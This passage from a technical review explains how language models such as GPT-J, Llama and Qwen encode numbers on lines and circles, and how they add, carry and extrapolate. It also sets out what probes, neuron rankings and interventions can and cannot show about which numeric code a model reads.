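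Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because addition on a line would be too imprecise. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers along it. For answers below 100, fewer than 20% of the sums were right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. If the R² describes how well the line predicts each number, the typical error is 1.6 per number and 2.2 for a sum of two. The error in a sum would then be below one half about 18% of the time, which agrees with their result. But it would be below 5 about 97% of the time, so the same line would be precise enough if the network also had the exact units digit.

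GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. Of its wrong numeric answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high, so the units digit is right and the rough magnitude is wrong. Failing to carry would also make answers 10 too low, but only when the units digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant concentration of these errors in such sums, so they attribute them to the step that reads the answer from the helix. GPT-J's logits have a strong wave of period 10, which also raises the logits for answers 10 above and 10 below the correct one. The logits also slope slightly downward, which would explain why low answers are more common than high ones.

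### How a network adds two angles

GPT-J computes a + b mostly at the last token. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to that token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. About 1% of the model's neurons are enough to answer 80% of the prompts when the rest stay at their average activation.

Building the new helix requires a nonlinear step, because the standard formula for adding angles multiplies their coordinates:

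cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this approach the Clock algorithm, a name taken from earlier research on small networks trained only on modular addition. They report that Liu and colleagues (2022) found that such networks generalise when they learn circular representations, and that Nanda and colleagues (2023) explained this result by angle addition. But Zhong and colleagues (2023) later found that some of these networks use a different algorithm, which they named Pizza, and Yip and colleagues (2024) described how the neurons in Pizza networks work.

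The alternative starts by adding the two vectors, which the residual stream does anyway. The sum of two vectors of equal length points halfway between them, so for 3 and 4 on the circle of period 10 it points to 126°. For 8 and 9 it points to 306°. Doubling either angle gives 252°, the position of 7. The network therefore only has to double an angle, which five ReLU neurons can do approximately. Each responds to vectors near its preferred direction (0°, 72°, 144°, 216° or 288°) and writes a vector at twice that angle. For 3 + 4, with the sum scaled to length 1, the neuron at 72° has an activation of 0.59, the neuron at 144° has 0.95, and the other three have zero. The two active neurons write vectors at 144° and 288°, which add up to a vector pointing to 252°.

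Yip and colleagues described the neurons as doing numerical integration, in which a sum over neurons with many preferred directions approximates an integral over all directions. The method fails for digits that are five apart, such as 1 and 6, because they lie on opposite sides of the circle of period 10, so their vectors cancel and leave no direction to double. Adding a circle of period 5 fixes this, since 1 and 6 are at the same point on it.

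Gated MLPs can follow the Clock formula more directly because they multiply two readouts. The activation function distorts the product, but adding a second neuron with both readouts negated cancels the distortion, so two gated neurons compute the product exactly. A circle needs four products, or eight neurons, while odd versus even needs one product, or two neurons.

It isn't clear which method GPT-J uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that its MLPs read helices for a and b and write one for a + b, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication. The helix for a + b explains less of Llama's computation than of GPT-J's, and they suspect that Llama uses a modified algorithm because its MLPs are gated.

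### Llama adds months in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by first computing 6 + 8 = 14 as an ordinary sum and then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could instead rotate August halfway round, a form of angle addition that seems well suited to cyclic quantities.

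They used distributed alignment search to locate the starting month, the offset and the answer in the activations at the last token. Before the MLP of layer 18, they could change the month or the offset separately and get the expected answer more than 95% of the time. After that MLP, they could no longer do this reliably, but they could change the answer itself. The same layer also combines the inputs in problems about weekdays, hours and plain addition. They couldn't reliably recover a circle for the answer right after this layer's MLP, and one appeared only in layers 22 to 25.

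Patching activations between tasks gives the clearest evidence. Copying the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. Copying activations from the August question into an addition prompt made it answer 14. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers in the addition prompt, although both sums correspond to September, so the model hadn't yet reduced the sum to a month at the point where the activations were copied.

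The second step, from 14 to February, seems to cause many of the model's mistakes. For offsets of up to twelve months, Llama answers 82% of questions correctly, and most of its errors come from questions that run past the end of the year. When the model answered incorrectly, patching still showed a correct sum in 63% of cases. For example, the activations for "twenty months after October" could contain 30 although the model named the wrong month. Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse how the model converts sums to months. It may subtract 12 from any sum above 12, which would require a threshold test on a magnitude.

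The model computes the sum with base-10 periods. Feucht and colleagues trained linear readouts on plain addition for waves of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used the readouts' directions to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours to chosen values, but they had to make the changes ten times as strong as the model's own signals.

They also found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of its MLP, that write these waves. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping only these neurons in that MLP gave 86% accuracy, with most of the new errors on sums of two large numbers. The neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period. In the cyclic tasks, about 17 of them read one input through the gate and the second through the other readout, as multiplying coordinates requires. In plain addition, both readouts respond to both numbers, so the Clock formula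 doesn't describe all of the computation.

Adding waves with shorter periods separates the right digit more clearly from the others. If the logit of each candidate digit comes only from a circle of period 10, the right digit leads its neighbours by 1 − cos 36°, or 0.19. Adding equally strong waves of periods 5 and 2 increases its smallest lead over any other digit to 2.5. In Llama, two neurons handle odd versus even, and removing only these two moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

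### Addition without carries

In the experiments with months, activations that should have produced 14 also raised the probability of 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds in these tasks because the sums are small. We would also expect this result from the six periods. They all divide 100, so 14 and 114 share the same point on every circle. Only a signal outside the circles, such as the line in a number helix, can distinguish them.

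Periods that share no common factor would cover a longer range. Residue number systems use this idea to represent a whole number by its remainders after division by several such periods. With 13 and 16, every number from 0 to 207 has its own pair of remainders. The number 36 becomes (10, 4) and 59 becomes (7, 11). Adding each remainder separately gives (17, 15), and subtracting 13 from 17 leaves (4, 15), the code for 95. No carry passes between the two additions, so the system suits fast arithmetic on large numbers.

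Comparing numbers is hard in such a system. You can't tell which of (10, 4) and (7, 11) is the larger number by comparing remainders, because the first remainder is larger in one pair and the second is larger in the other. No weighting of the remainders helps. A single linear readout could compare numbers only if some sum f(n mod 13) + g(n mod 16) always rose with n. Adding 13 to n leaves f unchanged, so g would have to rise every time. But after sixteen such additions the second remainder returns to its starting value, so g can't have risen every time.

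Small errors are also costly. If noise changes the first remainder of 95 from 4 to 5, the pair (5, 15) stands for 31.

Language models use only part of this idea. The periods 2 and 5 share no common factor, so together they determine the units digit. For example, an odd sum that is a multiple of 5 ends in 5. Models represent the overall size with longer periods and a line instead of more short periods, so a small error in these shifts the number only slightly.

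Periodic codes are neither magnitude codes nor place codes. A readout from a circle of period 10 that peaks at 95 also peaks at 5, 15 and 25, so it neither rises steadily nor responds to a single range. But a circle whose period is much longer than the range of values being coded can act as either kind, because those values cover only part of a wave. Circles with short periods suit remainders and fine distinctions, and circles of any period allow the rotations that Haiku's boundary heads use to shift one curve along another.

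### Carries in long sums

The rough-plus-exact scheme doesn't scale well to numbers with many digits. Models that read and write one digit at a time usually write the leading digit first, so they need the carry from the lower digits before they have written any of them.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models estimate this carry as a magnitude. The researchers studied Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. They compute a column's carry potential by dividing the sum of the next column to the right by 10, the one after that by 100, and so on, then adding the results. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, and adding it to the hundreds digits, 1 + 3 + 1, gives 6 as the first digit of the answer.

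If the model's estimate is noisy, errors should be common when the potential is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. Qwen3-4B's errors followed this pattern, and a noise level of 0.05 fit them best (R² = 0.80). The carry limits the model's accuracy more than the column sum does. Wen and colleagues computed each digit from linear readouts of the column sum and the potential, and got 86.7% of the digits right. Using the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

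A simpler explanation, proposed in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), is that models look only one column to the right. It predicts errors in many of the same places. The paper tested three-digit sums and found that models tend to get the hundreds digit right only when the tens digits alone determine whether there is a carry. With two numbers, they do unless they add up to exactly 9. The next table adds the carry potential for one example of each type.

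| Sum | Tens column | Carry potential | Does the tens column settle the carry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | 5 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 236 + 125 = 361 | 5 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | 11 | 1.15 | Yes |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | 1.01 | No |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | 0.98 | No |

Both explanations predict trouble in the last two rows. They disagree about a sum such as 249 + 149, where the tens digits add up to 8 and the potential is 0.98. Looking one column ahead is enough, because 8 plus a carry of 1 is below 10. But with noise of 0.05, an estimated potential would cross the threshold about a third of the time.

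The other evidence for a continuous potential is also inconclusive. A linear readout of the potential, rounded down, gave the right carry 92.1% of the time, while a classifier trained on the carry reached 96.8%. When Wen and colleagues moved final-layer activations from the average for the answer 4 towards the average for the answer 5, cases near the boundary switched after smaller changes than typical cases did. But that direction separates two output digits, so moving along it would probably change the answer whichever code the model used for the carry.

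Probes for carries have a related problem. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), probes for carries in three-digit sums began to improve around layer 14 and approached 100% accuracy by layer 19. But probes for the sum itself reached the same accuracy at the same layer, so the carry probes may be detecting the answer. Similarly, in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, an intervention seemed to locate the carry in the middle layers, but the carry perfectly matched the answer's tens digit in the test examples. *MIB*'s explanation is that the signal is probably that digit.

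Interventions on separate digits are more informative. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified different groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. To test whether the units group passes on a carry, it replaced that group's activations in 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 347 + 415 = 762. The result should be 572 if the group produces only the units digit, and 582 if it also sends a carry. The paper treats its interventions as further evidence that each digit position has its own circuit. If the units circuit doesn't send the carry, another part of the network has to supply it, which it could do by roughly estimating the whole sum.

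Carries that run through several columns are the hardest. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a one-layer model for five-digit addition, built by Quirke and Barez, that fails on 77778 + 22222 = 100000. The carry potential for the leading digit is exactly 1, but it would be 0.99999 if the first number were 77777. The noise in a magnitude code would have to be far below 0.00001 to distinguish these two values, and ten times smaller for each further digit.

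A place code for column sums avoids this problem. A column that sums to 10 or more produces a carry, a column that sums to 8 or less stops an incoming carry, and a column that sums to 9 passes it on. An attention head could therefore find the nearest column to the right whose sum isn't 9 and copy whether that column produces a carry. The precision required doesn't increase as the numbers grow, but the column sums have to be available at separate positions.

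A model can learn to represent carries explicitly when the text gives it a position to store them. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small transformer on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. The model encodes the incoming carry at the space and uses it to predict the next digit. In multiplication, a carry can take many values (up to 35 for two four-digit numbers). The activations at the spaces trace part of a ring, covering more of it in examples with more distinct carry values. The paper suggests that large pretrained models lack such a mechanism because their training data never required systematic carrying.

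## Using a code beyond the values seen in training

Language models process quantities that never appeared in their training examples, such as a line of 180 characters when no training line exceeded 150. The encoder, which turns the input into a code, then has to produce a usable code for the new value. The reader, which is the readout, neuron or attention head that uses the code, also has to return the right result for that value.

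### Readers that have only seen 1 to 50

Suppose a network is trained on the values 1 to 50 and then tested on 51 to 100. Its three tasks are to determine whether n is at least 26, whether a is larger than b, and whether a equals b. All three can use the same learned readout F. The threshold test checks whether F(n) is positive, the comparison checks whether F(a) − F(b) is positive, and the equality test uses two neurons to check whether F(a) and F(b) differ by less than a small tolerance.

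The four codes are:

- A linear magnitude code, for which training gives F(n) = n − 25.5.
- A one-hot place code with a unit for each value from 1 to 100. Training sets the weight of each unit up to 50 to its value minus 25.5. The other 50 weights stay at their starting value, here 0.
- A broad place code with six units that prefer 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Each response falls in a straight line from 1 at the preferred value to 0 ten away, so 37 activates the unit for 40 at 0.7 and the unit for 30 at 0.3. Weights equal to the preferred values minus 25.5 again give n − 25.5 for every trained value.
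- A circle of period 100, on which the wave sin(3.6° × (n − 25.5)) rises from 1 to 50.

| n | Magnitude | One-hot place | Broad place | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (trained) | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 0.79 |
| 48 (trained) | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0.99 |
| 55 | 29.5 | 0 | 12.25 | 0.96 |
| 80 | 54.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.28 |
| 90 | 64.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.79 |

The magnitude reader gets everything right, because the weight it learned on small values also applies to large ones.

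With the one-hot code, the unit for 55 switches on but has no trained weight, so F returns 0, as it would for a value halfway between 25 and 26. The threshold test therefore gives no answer for 55, and comparisons rank 55 below 48 and any two unseen values as equal.

With the broad code, the unit for 50 still responds to 55, but only at half strength, so 55 looks like a value just below 38. The threshold test still works up to 59, although the signal gets weaker as the value rises. Comparison fails much sooner, since 52 already looks smaller than 46. From 60 onwards, no unit responds.

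On the circle, F rises as the value goes from 1 to 50, then falls symmetrically from 51 to 100. The threshold test is right up to 75 and wrong from 76. Every comparison between two different unseen values comes out reversed. The equality test can still tell unseen values apart from one another, but it can't tell 55 from 46.

Matching on the circle works much better with an attention score. The score cos(3.6° × (k − q)) depends only on the difference between key and query, so the matrix that matches 30 with 30 also matches 80 with 80. With the one-hot code, a query of 80 gives every key the same score, because training never changed the row for 80 in the QK matrix. Tong and Pehlevan's networks could recognise equal pairs of new symbols because their symbols were random vectors spread over all the input dimensions, so the trained weights also applied to the new ones.

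Even the magnitude reader is only as accurate as its training required. Suppose it learns to test whether a > b by checking whether a − 1.009b − ½ is positive, when the weight on b should be 1. The test is correct for every pair of whole numbers up to 50, but it fails to identify 57 as larger than 56. Up to 100, it makes mistakes only on consecutive values. The quadratic attention score has the same weakness. If the learned score is 2.018qk − k² instead of 2qk − k², the highest-scoring key is correct up to q = 55 but one too high at q = 56.

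### Encoder failures and reader failures

The one-hot code fails in the reader, which lacks weights for the values from 51 to 100. Each of these values has its own code, so a few more examples would supply the weights. The broad code fails in the encoder from 60 onwards, because it gives all larger values the same code, with no unit active, and no reader can tell them apart. On the circle, the reader fails for new values up to 100, and the encoder fails after that because it gives 101 the same code as 1.

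The two kinds of failure need different tests. If we freeze the encoder and a new reader trained on a wider range succeeds, the code was usable all along. In the worked example, we also assumed that the magnitude keeps growing linearly beyond 50, but a real network has to learn this.

Ordinary token embeddings do not guarantee that a code will work beyond the values seen in training. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the embedding layer treats each number token as a separate category, with no built-in information that 10 is less than 11, and that rare forms of numbers get little training. *Nothing from Something* (2026) withheld single digits from a model the size of GPT-2 and found that the model generalised most easily to digits in the middle of the range and less easily towards either end. The paper suggests that the model interpolates between similar digits, and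 4 has more of these than 0 or 9. A broad place code would produce the same pattern.

### What bends a magnitude code

Four things can stop a magnitude from growing in a straight line.

The first is saturation. If the encoder uses a neuron whose output levels off, large values bunch together near its limit. The early-layer readouts of running counts described above flattened somewhat like this.

A logarithmic scale bunches large values too, which matters most for the equality test. A tolerance of 0.015 on the natural logarithm separates all values up to 50, but it treats 99 and 100 as equal because they are only 0.010 apart. However, the scale also reduces how far the reader must extrapolate. The code for 100 is 4.61 and the code for 50 is 3.91, so 100 lies only 18% beyond the largest code seen in training, rather than 100% as on a linear scale.

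Normalisation also shrinks the steps between large values. Suppose a and b lie along two perpendicular directions and the rest of the stream has length 50. After rescaling to length 1, the difference between a and b is 0.012 when they are 49 and 50, but only 0.007 when they are 99 and 100. A test that treats values within 0.01 of each other as equal can therefore distinguish the first pair but not the second. A comparison that uses only the sign of a − b still works, because normalisation multiplies both numbers by the same positive factor.

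When a model computes a count as an average over the context, it can misrepresent even values seen in training, because the same count is a smaller share of a longer context. For example, the encoded bracket depth shrinks as a list gets longer.

### Probes outside the trained range

In the classic test of embeddings, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (*Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, 2019) trained small networks to recover a number from its embedding, using 80% of the integers from −500 to 500, and then tested them on values out to ±2,000. The networks were accurate inside the training range but failed outside it. With word2vec embeddings, the predictions fell almost steadily as the true number rose, while with BERT they mostly stayed near the largest trained value.

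Much of this failure must come from the readers. When Wallace and colleagues trained readers on numbers between 0 and 9,999, the typical error on new numbers in that range was 62 with ELMo embeddings and 174 with GloVe, compared with 2,883 for random vectors. The embeddings of numbers above 500 therefore contain magnitude, but a reader trained only on smaller numbers can't recover it.

They also trained networks to pick the largest of five numbers, where guessing gives 20% accuracy. In the next table, the first column is for networks trained and tested on numbers from 0 to 99, and the other two are for networks trained on numbers from 0 to 150.

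| Embedding | Accuracy within 0–99 | Accuracy on 151–160 | Accuracy on 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 90% | 14% | 11% |
| GloVe | 90% | 19% | 21% |
| BERT | 95% | 35% | 14% |
| ELMo | 98% | 65% | 38% |
| Character network, untrained (CNN) | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Character network, trained (CNN) | 97% | 81% | 73% |
| Character network, trained (LSTM) | 98% | 88% | 82% |

Word vectors drop to chance, while networks that read numbers character by character hold up best. This is probably because every digit in 187 is familiar in its position, since the trained range already contains 1 as a hundreds digit, 8 as a tens digit and 7 as a units digit. One small place code per digit can therefore extend further than a code with one vector per number. The two trained character networks also had the advantage of learning the encoder and reader together.

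The same problem affected NAQANet, a full question-answering model. It scored 67.7 F1 (out of 100) on questions about the largest or smallest item in a passage. Adding an amount up to 20 to every number lowered its score by 3.6 points, while multiplying every number by a factor of 11 to 100 lowered it by 35.7.

The choice of probe also matters for newer models, because a probe without a suitable structure can make an encoder look worse than it is. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) built a fixed sinusoidal or binary code for integers into its probe and could almost always recover the exact integer from a number's embedding.

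### Readers that receive the number itself

Experiments that feed a network the raw number test how well the network extrapolates without an encoder. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained networks to return their input, using numbers from −5 to 5. Each network had three hidden layers of eight neurons, and they trained 100 networks for each activation function. When they tested the networks on numbers from −20 to 20, every nonlinear activation function gave errors that grew steeply outside the trained range. Functions that became nearly linear during training did better, while those that level off, such as tanh, always failed.

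Trask and colleagues scaled the errors in their arithmetic tests so that 100 is as bad as an untrained network. On sums outside the trained range, the best ordinary nonlinear network had an error of 42.6, which isn't surprising because it used ReLU6, a ReLU that stops rising at 6. A purely linear model had an error of 0.0. Their table shows that the linear model extrapolated for both addition and subtraction, although they write that no standard architecture did.

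Their solution for addition is a linear layer that pushes each weight towards −1, 0 or 1, which would remove small mismatches like the 0.9% in the comparison above. A second part handles multiplication by working on logarithms. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) reports that the combined unit extrapolates better than standard networks but has problems with its architecture, convergence and transparency.

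Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that, beyond the training data, a ReLU network's output soon becomes linear along any straight path away from the origin. They prove this for two-layer networks under the assumptions of neural tangent kernel theory, which treats networks as infinitely wide and training steps as infinitely small. In experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

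With a magnitude code, continuing in a straight line beyond the trained range works for a threshold or a comparison, because neither needs anything new there. It fails for the units digit, which drops from 9 to 0 at every multiple of ten. A ReLU network that has learned the drops up to 50 continues with n − 50, which is right for 57 but gives 13 instead of 3 for 63. Xu and colleagues propose putting the necessary nonlinearity into the features or the architecture. Encoding n on a circle of period 10 does this for the units digit.

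A network that extrapolates in a straight line can still get the slope wrong. Xu and colleagues prove that a network learns a linear target correctly everywhere if its training data cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, networks often failed when some inputs were always positive or one input never changed. Counts and years are always positive, so models that process them don't have this guarantee, although the theorem doesn't imply that they must fail.

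Trask and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the theorem. Training from −5 to 5 covers both directions on a single number line, so by the theorem a ReLU network should learn to return its input at any size. The most likely explanation is that the theorem assumes infinitely wide layers, while the tested networks had eight neurons per layer. Most current models also use smooth activations instead of ReLU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) found that a GELU network diverges on both sides, even though a single GELU neuron flattens towards zero on one side.

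### Counting past the trained length

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a running state, provide the clearest example of a magnitude code working beyond the values seen in training. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) trained two kinds of recurrent network to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100.

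An LSTM has a memory cell that can add and subtract fixed amounts without limit. When trained to recognize strings of n a's followed by n b's, the LSTM used dimensions of this cell as counters that rose with each a and fell with each b, and it worked up to n = 256. The state of a GRU stays between −1 and 1, so it cannot hold an unbounded count. The trained GRU made mistakes even within its training range, where it accepted strings with one b too many for n above 38.

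The LSTM fails later because its count drifts slowly. Its steps up and down differ slightly in size, and Weiss and colleagues give 0.99 and 0.98 as an illustration. If an error of half a step changes the answer, a mismatch of about 0.2% would cause the failure just after 256. In theory the LSTM can count forever, but training on short strings doesn't make its steps equal enough for that.

Weiss and colleagues also describe a case where an LSTM's cell counts correctly but its output loses information about the count. An LSTM usually passes its cell through tanh before other parts of the network can use it. The network can still test whether a counter is zero, but it can't compare two counters, because tanh(7) and tanh(8) differ by only 0.0000014.

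For transformers, the evidence is more mixed. *Rational Transductors* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to count modulo 5 on sequences of 40 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to 1,000. Accuracy fell to chance beyond 40 tokens. The paper attributes this to position encodings that are no longer valid, which would be an encoder failure, and treats the result as a fundamental limit of standard transformers.

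Whether a transformer generalizes to sequences longer than those in its training data depends on the task. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) proves that, for some tasks, training on sequences up to some finite length is enough to keep a model's error within a chosen bound at all longer lengths. In its experiments, the test loss levelled off as sequences grew. Counting modulo 5 is especially hard for attention, because one extra token changes the answer but barely changes the average that attention computes. Results on that task are therefore weak evidence about whether a transformer trained on counts up to 50 could apply a threshold to a count of 60.

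Length tests can also change two things at once, because longer inputs often include position labels the model has never seen. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) separates the two by making inputs longer without adding new address tokens, and compares nine position encodings on the same training data.

### Continuous and Fourier number embeddings

Some researchers choose the code instead of leaving it to training. In *xVal* (2023), Golkar, Pettee and colleagues replace every number in a text with the same token and multiply that token's vector by the number. This is a pure magnitude code. A separate output predicts numbers as continuous values. They compare this encoding with four text encodings that write a number in scientific notation using one to five tokens.

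The hardest test used simulated planetary orbits. In the training data, the size of the first planet's orbit was either exactly 1 or above 1.16, and the time step took only certain values. The models had to infer values in the gaps.

| Encoding | Orbit size, trained values | Orbit size, in the gap | Time step, in the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVal | 0.000051 | 0.00016 | 0.00125 |
| Five tokens per number | 0.145 | 0.00407 | 0.00631 |
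| Three tokens | 0.000004 | 0.00699 | 0.00469 |
| Two tokens | 0.000004 | 0.00907 | 0.00820 |
| One token for each rounded number | 0.000007 | 0.0118 | 0.0104 |

The entries are mean squared errors. For orbit sizes in the gap, xVal's error is about 25 times smaller than that of the best text encoding. On values seen in training, three of the text encodings are more accurate than xVal. Except for the one using the five-token encoding, the text models never predicted a value they hadn't seen for that parameter, much as a one-hot output unit that has had no training is never selected.

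These tests measure interpolation, because the gaps lie inside the trained range, though Golkar and colleagues call them out-of-distribution. The comparison also changes two things at once, because xVal's input and output are both continuous. A version of xVal with extra tanh-scaled vectors for different orders of magnitude generally did worse in the gaps.

xVal would have difficulty with numbers far beyond its training range. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* that xVal has to scale all inputs to between −5 and 5 to keep layer normalisation from distorting them. If 50 maps to 5, then 100 maps to 10, which is outside that interval. If the designer leaves room for larger numbers, the values seen in training end up closer together.

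Fourier embeddings avoid this by giving each number a point on many circles, with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy on more than 100,000 test examples. For six-digit decimal addition, its embedding reached 99% accuracy with 64 times less data than ordinary embeddings needed. The encoder is a formula that gives every number up to its longest period a distinct code, so any failure on new values below that limit comes from the reader. Training on 1 to 50 covers all of the circle of period 10 but only half of the circle of period 100, so a reader could get the last digit of 83 right and still misjudge the number's size.

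*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes an encoder that adds a logarithmic magnitude to such circles. The logarithm keeps rising as the value grows, but it passes through a trained MLP, which may not extrapolate correctly beyond its training data.

Kreitner and colleagues propose BitTokens, which give each of the 64 bits of a standard floating-point number its own dimension. Numbers from 64 to 100 use an exponent that doesn't occur between 1 and 50, but each of its bits has already taken both values in training. For positive numbers, the bit pattern read as a binary integer rises with the number, so a comparison whose weights double from bit to bit would still work past 50. However, *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) notes that floating-point embeddings lose the last digits of long numbers. With 53 significant bits, for example, 9,007,199,254,740,993 gets the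 same code as the integer before it.

Kreitner and colleagues also compared five encodings on the same tasks, using small GPT-2-style models. BitTokens were nearly perfect on comparison and single-step arithmetic. FoNE learned addition but was weak at multiplication and division, and xVal did poorly on everything. The researchers gave xVal a logarithmic scale to fit 29 powers of ten. On that scale, changing the fifteenth digit moves the code by less than 10⁻¹⁵, which is far too little for a network to detect. Their main experiments don't test numbers beyond the trained range, so this result is about precision rather than extrapolation.

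Wallace and colleagues found a similar weakness in the simplest magnitude code, which uses a number's value, on a logarithmic scale, as its whole embedding. On new numbers within the trained range, a model using this code picked the largest of five with 99% accuracy for numbers up to 99, but only 68% for numbers up to 9,999. Their trained character CNN reached 88% on the larger range. In principle, a comparison needs only one weight per number, so the model probably had trouble learning to separate values that lie so close together.

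None of these experiments isolates the effect of the code on extrapolation. Wallace and colleagues kept the task and reader fixed and tested beyond the training range, but left the pure magnitude code out of that test. Golkar and colleagues compared a magnitude code with discrete tokens, but also changed the output and tested only inside the training range. A direct test would train the same reader on 1 to 50 with each of four codes (magnitude, one-hot, broad place and circle), then report the errors on 51 to 100 separately for thresholds, comparisons and matches.

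## Telling which code a computation reads

Nobody chose the code in a pretrained model, so researchers have to infer it from the activations. Most common measurements show only how the model stores a quantity, not which part of the stored pattern a computation uses. Qwen2.5, for example, stores numbers along a curve but compares them along one direction, so a correct description of the curve would give the wrong idea of how the model compares numbers.

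### What a linear probe shows

Linear probes also recover n from place codes, including those with broad tuning curves. If each unit responds with 1 at its preferred value and 0.5 at the two neighbouring values, multiplying each unit's response by half its preferred value and summing the results gives exactly n.

Testing the probe on values left out of its training helps only a little. If we train it on even numbers and choose the smallest weights that fit, we get these same weights away from the ends of the range, so the probe also gets odd numbers right. The test would detect a strict one-hot code, because the units for odd numbers would have no trained weights, but it can't distinguish a broad place code from a straight line.

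A probe's fit tells us nothing when the probe has far more weights than data points. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* trained probes with 4,096 weights on 26 numbers and got an R² of 1.0 at every layer. A probe of that size would usually fit the same numbers just as well if they were shuffled.

An accurate probe can recover information that the model doesn't use. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, a probe on Llama-2-7B identified the larger of two numbers in different notations 98.4% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 50.8% of the time. The model almost always named the second number. Only the prompts for the model's own answers included a worked example, but that small difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

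*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted without regularisation tend to pick out features that fail under intervention. Regularisation penalises large weights, so the fitted probe relies less on directions in which the activations barely vary. One of the paper's test cases is the birth year of named people in Llama-2-7B. Earlier work had found a direction that changes the model's answers about birth years, so if a probe's direction doesn't change them, that failure is due to the probe.

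An intervention can show which code a model reads only if we measure its effect on the model's own output, not on a probe's accuracy. Bassi and Tomar removed the dimensions that contain a number curve, and probe accuracy dropped far more than when they removed random dimensions. This confirms that the information was in those dimensions, but not that the model reads them.

### The selection rule decides what number neurons look like

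Researchers can also inspect single neurons, which seems more direct, but a model has too many to inspect them all, so they rank them first. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* shows how much the ranking matters. It recorded neurons in 17 models, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, on the prompt "The number is n" for n from 1 to 40. Every model had neurons that tracked n closely, and the best one in each had a correlation with n of 0.68 to 0.98 on held-out data.

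Ranking by linear correlation returned only rising neurons. The audit then ranked neurons by how well a parabola, which can peak inside the range, fitted their responses. A neuron counted as bell-shaped if the parabola explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variance than a straight line did and peaked between 5 and 36.

| Family | Models | Bell-shaped share of the top 30 | Correlation between digit and word tuning |
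|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |
| Mistral | 2 | 17–40% | 0.60–0.70 |
| Phi | 2 | 13–27% | 0.59–0.68 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 | 0–23% | 0.51–0.69 |
| Qwen | 7 | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |

The last column covers all well-tuned bell-shaped neurons, which number in the hundreds or thousands in every model. It compares each neuron's responses to numerals such as "17" with its responses to words such as "seventeen". A neuron that only detects the token "17" should not respond to the word. In Llama, Phi and Mistral, the correlations were above those of random neurons (0.30 to 0.51), which means that many of the bell-shaped neurons respond at least partly to the number itself. In Qwen, most of them seem to depend on the digits.

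The parabola rule is fairer than linear correlation, but it still misses the narrow units of a sharp place code. If a neuron responds only to the number 20, a parabola explains 3% of the variance in its responses, so the neuron would never reach the top 30. If the response instead falls gradually to zero over ten values on either side of 20, a parabola explains 57%.

The rule can also classify rising neurons as bell-shaped. Suppose a neuron's response grows up to n = 10 and then stays level. A straight line explains 46% of the variance, and a parabola that peaks at 26 explains 82%, so the rule would classify the neuron as bell-shaped although its response never falls. The shares in the table could therefore be too low or too high. The audit plots one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B with a clear peak near 18, so at least some of the responses are bell-shaped.

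None of this shows which neurons the later layers use, because the audit didn't intervene on number neurons. When it forced single neurons for concepts such as Paris to stay active, the text got worse instead of shifting toward the concept. Adding a direction across the whole residual stream did shift the text toward the concept.

### What distances between activations leave open

Researchers can compare the distances between activations without selecting neurons. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences and averaged its activations. If the model spaces numbers logarithmically, the averages for 10 and 20 should be as far apart as those for 100 and 200.

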